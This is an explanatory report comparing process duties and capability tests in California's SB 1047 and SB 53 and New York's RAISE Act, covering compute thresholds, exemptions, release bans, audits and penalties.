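# Process-based obligations in California and New York frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

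## What separates a duty to follow a process from a test a model must pass?

Process-based obligations are legal duties to write something down, follow it, publish it or report it to the state. In artificial intelligence (AI) regulation, they fall on the companies that build the most powerful models. A company can meet these obligations whatever its model can do, whereas under a test that a model must pass, whether the company may release the model depends on the result.

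Legislators in California and New York have drafted rules of both kinds since 2024. The enacted laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, consist almost entirely of process duties. Illinois had a law of the same type by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's first attempt, SB 1047, started from a finding about what a model could do. Both legislatures later passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but the governors rejected both bans.

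### Frontier models and the compute threshold

These laws apply to "frontier" models, but the word "frontier" has no agreed meaning, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out. It is usually defined by comparison with other models. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, use it for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable "foundation models", which are models that take a great deal of data and computing to build and can power many applications.

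Companies can't easily tell in advance whether a law applies to them if its definition changes with every model release. Legislators therefore use training compute, the total number of calculations a computer performs to train a model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 such operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 20,000 of them would have to run continuously for half a year to reach 10^26.

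Compute is an attractive threshold mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The calculation takes little effort, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Staying under the threshold by training with less compute generally produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the legislator wanted. Training costs also rise with compute, so small firms mostly stay out of scope.

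A large model is not necessarily dangerous. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve a closer look, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a compute figure should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The California and New York bills are consistent with this advice, since none of them forbids a model because of its size. Crossing the threshold of 10^26 operations brings the developer under the law, and the law's other provisions determine what follows.

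The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which attached reporting duties to it. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower one, 10^25. Any fixed threshold will become outdated, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a newer way around the threshold, in which a developer spends computing power when the model answers instead of when it learns, by letting it reason longer or try many times. An ability that once took 10^26 training operations might then take only 10^24. None of the threshold regimes the paper surveys attaches a duty to computing power used when the model answers.

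Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 crossed the threshold in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run it knew of in mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about five times the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above anything yet trained, which looks wrong given these figures. But the figures are outside estimates, and some are close to educated guesses. Epoch AI marks its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, as speculative. Often only the developer knows for certain whether its model is over the threshold.

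Most of the texts also set a dollar threshold. The final SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act drop the training-cost threshold and apply their heavier duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

The closer look Heim and Koessler describe is usually a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can carry out acts such as building a biological weapon or attacking infrastructure, or give someone serious help in doing so.

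To test for biological risk, evaluators might ask volunteers with no laboratory training to plan how to produce a pathogen. Half can use the model and the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the model. If the group with the model does much better, the model provides help that the volunteers could not easily find elsewhere.

The April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "hazardous capability" as one that enables harm which "would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". ("Covered model" was the bill's term for the models in scope.) The definition also included abilities that appear only after outside experts have retrained the model to bring them out. This standard is demanding because testers who find nothing may simply not have tried hard enough.

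An evaluation also does not settle whether a model passes. Somebody has to decide how much better the first group must do before the model fails, and whether safeguards added afterwards can change that result. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues still complained of "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". A legislator who wants a pass mark has to set one despite that lack.

### Performance-based and management-based rules

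Scholars of regulation had names for the two approaches long before anyone applied them to AI. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) defines performance regulation as specifying a target or outcome and leaving the method to the firm. A common example is a limit on pollution. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash describe setting a "desired level of emissions" as the traditional approach. A factory may meet the limit by fitting a filter, changing its fuel or producing less, and an inspector measures its emissions.

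*Management-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Lazer, defines its subject as regulation that directs firms to carry out a planning process aimed at a public goal. In food safety, one of the paper's cases, a food processor under such a rule works out where contamination could get in, writes a plan for controlling those points and keeps records. The inspector reads the plan and checks that the staff follow it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the approach can work well where firms differ from one another and their results are hard to monitor.

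An evaluation gate is a legal rule that lets a developer release a model only if its test results meet a stated condition. It is loosely the AI counterpart of an emissions limit, but a capability test measures what a model could help someone do if they tried, whereas a chimney reading measures the pollution itself. A duty to write and follow a safety plan is much closer to its counterpart in food plants.

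### Four legal forms

In practice a legislature has more than two options, because it also has to choose who judges the model and when.

The strictest arrangement is a licence, where an agency reviews the test results and grants or withholds permission, much as a medicines regulator does with a new drug. For AI, licensing has mostly appeared in proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals, four of which include compute figures. Two of those four would require a licence or monitoring for training above 10^25 operations and prohibit training above 10^27.

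No California or New York bill makes a model's release depend on an agency's assessment of test results. The closest provision is in the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That statement is a registration that covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and it does not include test results.

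A legislature can instead let the developer judge its own model, as SB 1047 proposed in the spring of 2024. A company that could "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities could certify this to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, and be exempt from most of the bill's duties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed this provision as the "positive safety determination"; the April draft renamed it the "limited duty exemption". No official had to approve the company's finding in advance. A company that could not make that finding could still train the model, but would have to meet all of the bill's duties.

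A general release ban specifies the outcome the legislature wants to prevent, but not a test the model must pass. As first passed, New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model committing serious crimes with no meaningful human intervention.

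Under such a ban, the company first decides for itself what is unreasonable. If the attorney general disagrees and sues, a judge decides, most likely after the model is already in use. New York's penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also seek an injunction. The ban covers dangers that nobody thought to test for, but it leaves even a careful developer unsure what is prohibited.

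Both states finally chose duties to plan, publish and report, and what counts as a breach of these duties is quite different. Under the final RAISE Act, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or departs from its own safety framework. A model being dangerous is not itself one of these grounds. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

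The last item on that list makes the distinction somewhat less clear. The framework has to describe how the company sets its capability thresholds and how it reviews the results when deciding whether to deploy. If a company writes there that it will not release a model above a certain threshold, it has set its own test for release, and the state can hold the company to it. The company chooses the threshold and may revise it if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days.

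SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, as passed, each combined a process duty with a test for the model. Both required a written safety plan and banned unreasonably risky releases, so a developer could have followed its plan fully and still have broken the law.

### The frameworks companies already had

The plans in these bills follow a practice that AI companies had already begun. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, both before Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and in the same month the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish similar documents. These documents all follow much the same pattern, in which the company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, undertakes to test for them, and says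 what safeguards it must have in place before it goes further. Each company chose its own tests and consequences, and decided for itself whether to keep its promise. In the findings of the final RAISE Act, New York's legislators described such frameworks as an existing industry best practice and complained that not every developer discloses enough. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable by the state.

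### How a governor can stop or rewrite a bill

A California governor can sign a bill, let it become law unsigned or veto it, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but it last did so in 1979, according to the California Globe. In practice, a veto ends a bill, and its supporters have to start again with a new one.

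New York governors can also negotiate a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill in exchange for the legislature's agreement to pass a second bill changing it, usually between January and March. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives a made-up example. The legislature votes to cut a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000, the governor dislikes the change but wants to avoid the publicity of a veto, and they settle on $12,000. The negotiations are closed to the public, and as far as the group knows, the result is a handshake agreement. The first bill is the law until the governor signs the second.

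Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with a memorandum objecting that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that her signature was conditional on agreed amendments. She signed those on 27 March 2026. Until then, New York's statutes included a ban on unreasonably risky releases that the governor and the legislative leaders had already agreed to remove.

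### The texts compared

- **16 April 2024:** SB 1047 as amended in the California Senate, with the limited duty exemption. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed amendments that eliminated the exemption.
- **28–29 August 2024:** the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as both houses passed it, with a safety plan and a release ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, as Foley & Lardner record.
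- **June 2025:** the RAISE Act as passed, also with a safety plan and a release ban. It cleared the state senate on 12 June, as its sponsor Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, announced.
- **29 September 2025:** SB 53, which Newsom signed that day and which LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. It rests on published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports.
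- **27 March 2026:** the RAISE Act as amended, which replaces the June 2025 text with duties close to California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

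## How would SB 1047's original safety determination have worked?

From February to June 2024, a developer's duties under SB 1047 depended mainly on whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in its model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, treated this determination as the core of the bill's requirements for developers.

At first, every developer of a covered model had to check before training whether it could make this "positive safety determination". The amendments of 16 April that renamed it the "limited duty exemption" also changed "shall" to "may", so a company could skip the check and accept the duties. SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, called the change "largely a shift in terminology". That was a fair description of the test, whose wording stayed the same, but the amendments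 also removed the obligation to check.

Wiener argued that without testing, nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25, and safety tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. The April draft also covered models trained with less compute if their developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

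### What counted as a hazardous capability

The California Legislature's April draft listed the harms that a model with a hazardous capability could help someone cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million or more of damage, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
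- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A harm counted only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. Wiener and the bill's sponsors wanted this condition to exclude information easily found elsewhere, such as online, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

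The definition also included abilities that appear only after outside experts have modified the model to demonstrate them. The experts could train it further, connect it to tools or data, combine it with other software or remove its safeguards. A model that refused every question about growing a pathogen, but answered well once experts had trained the refusals away, would have had a hazardous capability under this rule. To earn the exemption, a developer therefore had to show that the model lacked the underlying ability, not just that it refused to use it.

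Besides establishing that the model lacked a hazardous capability, the developer had to exclude the possibility that it "may come close" to one, after allowing for a reasonable margin of safety and for later modifications. The draft did not specify how wide the margin should be or how much modification to allow for. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a largely favourable post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that training a model for ten times as long might count as a modification, and suggested a cut-off at 25% of additional compute. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June set a similar limit, under which anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of its original training compute would have created a new model and been responsible for it themselves.

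### Before training

A company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the April draft let it compare the planned model with a suitable reference model. The planned model qualified for the exemption if it would score lower than the reference model on all relevant benchmarks, which are standard tests of general performance, and would have no greater general capability. The reference model could be one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or one that already had the exemption.

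It was reasonable to ask developers for this comparison before training. Even *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a hostile newsletter post from the week of the bill's introduction, accepted that developers can forecast benchmark scores fairly well before training, though it argued that they can't forecast every specific ability that will emerge. The comparison avoided that problem by relying on tests already run on a stronger model. *Thoughts on SB 1047* expected that perhaps three organisations at the frontier would have to make the case for an exemption from scratch, while everyone else would point to a stronger model that was already exempt.

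The developer would have had to consider industry practice and relevant federal and state guidance when making the comparison. It would then have sent the state a certificate, under penalty of perjury, stating the basis for its conclusion.

The draft allowed for forecasts that turned out wrong. A developer that had made a good-faith error stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties for non-exempt models. Because the deadline was counted from the end of training, a developer that learned in the fourth month after training that its model was more capable than expected was outside this protection. Its position then depended on whether its original finding had been reasonable.

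### Training without the exemption

Before training began, a developer without the exemption had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down fully. It had to follow the applicable guidance and put a safety and security protocol in place, with senior staff responsible for carrying it out. The draft also told developers not to begin training at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. ("Critical harm" meant the harms on the list above.)

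The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would be sufficient to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. The developer also had to explain, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, how they allowed for expert fine-tuning, other modifications and the safety margin. The developer thus set its own standard for passing, but it had to do so before it saw the results and give the state a copy of the protocol.

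After training, the developer would have run the tests. If the results met the required standard, the model would have been exempt from most of the duties. The developer would then have had to certify its methods and results to the state, again under penalty of perjury, but could have done so up to 30 days after the model went on the market. The state therefore might not have seen the test results until the public was already using the model.

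If the test results did not meet the standard, the developer could still release the model, but it had to install reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the hazardous capability to cause critical harm. It also had to place requirements on companies that built on the model and make sure, as far as possible, that the model's actions could be traced to it and to the responsible user. Each year a senior executive had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and describe the model's hazardous capabilities and test results. The release ban applied only if an unreasonable risk remained despite these safeguards.

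The spring drafts contained no evaluation gate in the strict sense. A good result released the developer from its duties, while a bad one left those duties in place and required the developer to judge the remaining risk. It is also unclear whether the drafts banned unreasonably risky releases. The Senate Judiciary Committee read the instruction to "refrain" from such releases as a prohibition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection consulted a dictionary and concluded that the word arguably required developers only to try their best.

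### What the Frontier Model Division could do

The certificates would have gone to a new Frontier Model Division inside California's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed the annual certificates, published summaries, issued guidance, charged fees and advised the attorney general about possible violations. It would also have set up an optional scheme for accrediting outside auditors. It would not have had the power to approve or reject an exemption. Its guidance on the thresholds and benchmarks for the comparison route was not due until 1 July 2026.

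If the division thought a company had wrongly claimed the exemption, it could refer the matter to the attorney general, who could sue. An exemption gave no protection if it was "unreasonable", meaning the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. Under the draft, a risk or weakness was foreseeable only if it had been identified before the model's release by another developer of a comparable model, a government body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or a testing organisation cited by one of those bodies.

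Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. A court could also order the developer to stop or delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Some of the bill's supporters thought this left too much to the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that big technology firms should not be "grading their own homework". It asked for audits by the division or by independent firms the division had certified.

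### Two models above the threshold

The April draft could treat two models differently even if both were over the compute threshold. Suppose a company already has an exemption for Robin, a hypothetical model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

A second company plans to train a model called Wren using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. The company expects Wren to score below Robin on every relevant benchmark and to have no greater general capability, and it certifies this to the Frontier Model Division before training. It can then train Wren without a protocol, a shutdown mechanism or dangerous-capability tests, and can publish the model for anyone to download. It still has to report some incidents within 72 hours, such as Wren engaging in sustained unsafe behaviour that no user requested. If Wren turns out to be stronger than Robin after training, the company has 30 days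 to report its error and must stop running the model until the missing precautions are in place.

A third company plans to train a model called Heron with 10^27 operations and expects it to outperform every exempt model. The company therefore can't rely on a comparison with an exempt model, so it secures its systems, builds a shutdown mechanism and writes a protocol. For biological weapons, the protocol might have outside experts retrain Heron to answer freely and then run a volunteer trial like the one described earlier. The company sets in advance how small the difference between the two groups must be, and does something similar for cyberattacks and autonomous crime.

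If Heron stays under every limit, the company certifies the results and most of its duties end. Heron also becomes a new reference model, so other companies can get exemptions for weaker models. If the volunteers with Heron do much better, the company keeps its duties. It may still be able to offer Heron through its own servers, with filters that block dangerous requests, if the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Publishing Heron for download would be very hard to justify, because anyone could repeat the experts' retraining.

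*Thoughts on SB 1047* identified a weak point in the chain of comparisons. If a court later overturned Robin's exemption, Wren's would have lost its basis, and the draft had no rule for that case.

### Proving a negative

Critics objected most often that no developer could show what the exemption required. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, the policy analyst Ball (2024) wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that a model had no hazardous capabilities, which is very hard for a general-purpose tool. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* described the exemption as the precautionary principle written into law.

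*California's Effort to Strangle AI* gave the example of a hacker with poor English who poses as the IT director of a wastewater plant and asks a language model for an email telling employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polite, convincing message, and the hacker adds a malicious link. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote such an email in the post's test. Whether the email leads to $500 million of damage depends largely on how well the plant protects itself, which the model's developer cannot know.

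The example is a weaker objection to the bill than it seems, because GPT-4 was probably below the compute threshold. A hacker could therefore get the same email without a covered model, and the definition excluded such help. The June draft made this clearer by also excluding harms that a person could cause as easily with an exempt model. A developer had to consider what its new model added to what was already available.

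The April text of SB 1047 required a developer to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability. In June, an amendment replaced that phrase with "provide reasonable assurance" and stated that the new wording did not mean full or practical certainty. Neither version required a guarantee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) counts the claim that developers had to "prove" safety among the main distortions of the debate. The critics had a better case in April than in June, because the April standard was demanding. Developers had to reasonably exclude the possibility that a model may come close to a hazardous capability, even after experts had modified it.

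The requirement covering modified models was the hardest to meet. The June draft required a developer to account for modifications others might make to its model using up to a quarter of the original training compute. The Assembly committee doubted that anyone could promise safety across such a wide range of modifications. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or word fragments. According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens.

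A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the determination's timing put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had established that it was safe. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also objected to certifying safety before testing had begun. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered this objection in April. The bill required a developer only to determine *whether* it could make the finding, and the committee expected that most developers could not do so before training. They would instead take the listed precautions and train the model. The committee read the text correctly, and making the determination optional largely resolved what remained of the timing problem.

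### Perjury

The perjury clause alarmed people who would never have had to sign a certificate. *California's Effort to Strangle AI* said a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. Chamber of Progress extended the worry to harm caused by any user of any app built on the model.

Wiener replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." In California, perjury requires wilfully stating something one knows to be false, as Brookings explains, and prosecutors seldom charge it because intent is hard to prove. An executive who certified an exemption after honest tests missed something would have risked a civil suit at most. The clause seems to have been meant for executives who hid a failed test, and they could have faced prosecution. Brookings reports a more modest worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause aggressively, and the bill's wording could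 not rule that out.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. Brookings cites a figure of 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for removing safeguards from the leading open models of 2024. *California's Effort to Strangle AI* concluded that the bill would "effectively outlaw" new open models.

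The bill would have effectively prevented anyone from publishing a model with a hazardous capability. *Thoughts on SB 1047* agreed, and considered this reasonable because publication is irreversible. But a developer could still have published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the model had earned the exemption, which also removed the duty to be able to shut it down. For a company that wanted to publish its models, the exemption was probably the most useful provision in the bill.

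Start-up founders and investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, nevertheless joined the larger companies' trade groups in opposing the bill in May. Wiener held a town hall on 30 May and promised further changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

### Why the Assembly committee removed the exemption

Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that the state senate passed the bill on 21 May with the exemption in it. The vote was 32 to 1. The amendments of 5 June kept the exemption but narrowed the definition of a covered model to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. They also deleted the definition's alternative test, which was based on benchmarks. This damaged the exemption, because its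 comparison route still referred to benchmarks in the definition.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. In its analysis, the committee said it was confusing to expect developers to assess a model before it exists, and quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument in support. It also argued that because the bill treats advanced models above a certain compute threshold as inherently risky, it "makes little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models".

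Neither reason is very convincing. The catch-22 argument rests on a misreading of the bill, and even if it were a valid objection to judging models before training, it would not apply to the exemption after testing. The second reason conflicts with the committee's own statement, in its discussion of the compute threshold, that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". If so, it was reasonable to exempt models that testing had shown to be harmless.

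A better argument for removing the exemption was that it relied on companies judging themselves. A company that judged wrongly would have had neither a protocol nor a shutdown mechanism when its model turned out to be dangerous. Requiring basic precautions from everyone limits the damage from a bad test. But the change, which the industry's complaint had helped bring about, also gave the industry more duties. The added burden would have fallen mostly on companies behind the frontier, which could no longer skip the paperwork by pointing to a stronger exempt model. A later note in *Thoughts on SB 1047* called the change regrettable for this reason, saying that it probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety.

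The committee also rewrote the surrounding provisions. It replaced the term "hazardous capability" with references to the risk of a model causing or enabling a critical harm. It removed the comparison with harms that were possible without a covered model because, it noted, the bill might not have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the robot's maker could have used a knife instead. It replaced that comparison with a narrower exclusion for publicly accessible information. The committee also closed a loophole that let a developer copy its own model onto different hardware and treat the copy as a "derivative" exempt from most duties.

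LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next version of the bill to 20 June, two days after the hearing. Under the committee's amendments, a company still had to keep a safety and security protocol, maintain a shutdown capability and certify its compliance every year, even if its tests found nothing dangerous. The amendments also replaced "refrain" with a plain prohibition on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

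## What did the vetoed version of SB 1047 require before a release?

The Assembly amended SB 1047 three more times after removing the exemption in June 2024, and the bill reached Governor Newsom in September. The final version kept the precautions for every covered model and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The definition of a covered model still combined the compute threshold with the $100 million cost threshold. Under the final text from the California Legislature, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute figures by 2027 and each year after, but could not have changed the dollar figures.

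The list of critical harms was close to the one in the spring drafts, with the same $500 million threshold for damage, but the final text was more precise about what counted. In a cyberattack, the model had to carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it. Harm from information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information elsewhere. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, gives the example of a bioweapon made with an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. The papers are public, but an ordinary person could not put them together, so the harm would have counted. (Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.)

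### Before training

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model and be able to shut it down, as in the spring drafts. The shutdown duty covered every copy the developer controlled but not copies others had downloaded, so a developer could publish an open-weight model and still comply.

The third requirement was a written safety and security protocol. It had to describe protections that would, if they worked, satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. It also had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and state when the developer would order a full shutdown.

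A third party had to be able to tell readily whether the developer was following the protocol. A promise to "test thoroughly for biological risks" would have failed, because nobody could tell whether the developer had broken it. A promise that outside biologists would test a version of the model with its refusals removed, and that a named executive would review their findings before release, would probably have met the requirement. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy. It could redact that copy for public safety, trade secrets or legal confidentiality, but the attorney general could ask for the full text.

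The spring drafts required the protocol to specify which test results would be good enough. The enrolled bill required only a testing procedure, so a developer no longer had to commit to a pass mark before seeing the results. Calvin explains the change by saying that testing can be iterative and that a company might not be able to specify its tests in advance. That is a fair reason to leave the list of tests open but a weaker reason to drop the pass mark, because a company can decide how much help with a bioweapon is too much before it knows exactly how it will measure that help.

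### Before release

The next set of duties applied before a developer made the model available to the public or to customers, or used it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company would have had to complete these steps before its own engineers could write software with a new model. Foley & Lardner (2024) had noted that the July version covered only commercial or public use, which left it unclear whether the duties applied to models used only in-house. The August amendments clarified that they did.

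The developer first had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record the tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep the records for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward. It also had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions and any resulting harm back to the model.

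As in the spring drafts, a bad result did not by itself prevent a release. The developer had to report the result in a signed statement, now to the attorney general, within 30 days of first use.

### The release ban

In addition to these duties, Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything other than training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

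The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, calls it "an extremely common legal standard" and explains it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. This explanation is circular, but courts have long experience with the idea from negligence cases, where they generally weigh how likely and serious a harm is against the value of the activity and the burden of making it safer.

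A test score is only part of the evidence for such a judgment. As with Heron, a developer could be justified in offering a model through its own servers, with filters, but not in publishing a model with the same score for anyone to download and retrain. A good score would also not have been enough if the developer had reason to know that its tests were weak.

The August amendments also changed the ban's wording. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed prohibiting release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text replaced "can" with "will" and "enable" with "materially enable". This changed the test from roughly what the model is able to do to what is likely to happen once people have it, which gives more weight to safeguards and to what an attacker could have done without the model.

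### How courts would have judged reasonable care

Several of the duties required "reasonable care", and section 22606(b) told courts what to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken it:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with similarly powerful models;
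- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

These factors were "relevant but not conclusive". A company could not have escaped liability just by showing that it had followed its own plan, because the plan might have been poor. Because companies would have been compared with other developers, the standard could also have risen without new legislation. If most companies began testing models with their refusals removed, a company that still tested only the finished product would have looked careless. The comparison would have been much less useful if the whole industry had poor practices.

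The list applied to the duties of reasonable care, and the release ban did not use that phrase, so a developer with an excellent protocol could not be sure that its release was lawful. A court would probably have considered similar evidence for both questions, but the bill did not require this.

### Audits and penalties

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with all of these requirements, including the ban. It would also have had to publish the report, with permitted redactions. The bill required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance and gave the company 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Employees could have told the state about an unreasonable risk even if their company had broken no law.

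The maximum penalties were still 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, now calculated on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. But the attorney general could seek these penalties only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

For other violations, the main remedy was an injunction. If a company never wrote a protocol and nothing went wrong, the state could ask a judge to order the company to write one, but it could not collect the 10% penalty. The state had a stronger case for a penalty if a release broke the ban, because it could argue that putting such a model on the market was itself an imminent threat, though the bill left that argument for the courts to resolve.

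The enrolled bill also required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify any customer using enough to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the computers that customer was renting.

### From an auditor's certificate to an annual audit

The Assembly committee's proposals in June had come closer to requiring outside approval. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the new Frontier Model Division before using or releasing a covered model.

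The certificate would have covered compliance with the bill, not a particular test score. But because the bill prohibited unreasonably risky releases, an auditor could hardly have certified compliance without judging how dangerous the model was. A state-accredited private firm could then have held up a release by refusing to sign. No other version of SB 1047 gave anyone outside the company that power.

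By the 3 July version, according to Foley & Lardner's summary, the bill no longer required a certificate before each release, only an annual certification by an outside auditor. The August amendments moved the first audit from 2028 to 2026 and gave the Government Operations Agency power to issue binding rules for auditors. Developers could still have released a model before an auditor had examined it.

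The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the larger changes on 15 August. Before then, a protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably risky model. The amendments instead required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which concerns their conduct rather than the result. A company that tested carefully but missed a danger nobody could have foreseen would have met this standard, though it might have failed the earlier one.

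The amendments also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division. They gave responsibility for the compute thresholds, safety guidance and auditor rules to the Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models expanded from five members to nine. They removed the penalty of perjury and the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies. Most importantly for developers, civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat.

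### What Anthropic asked for

Many of these changes match requests from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed.

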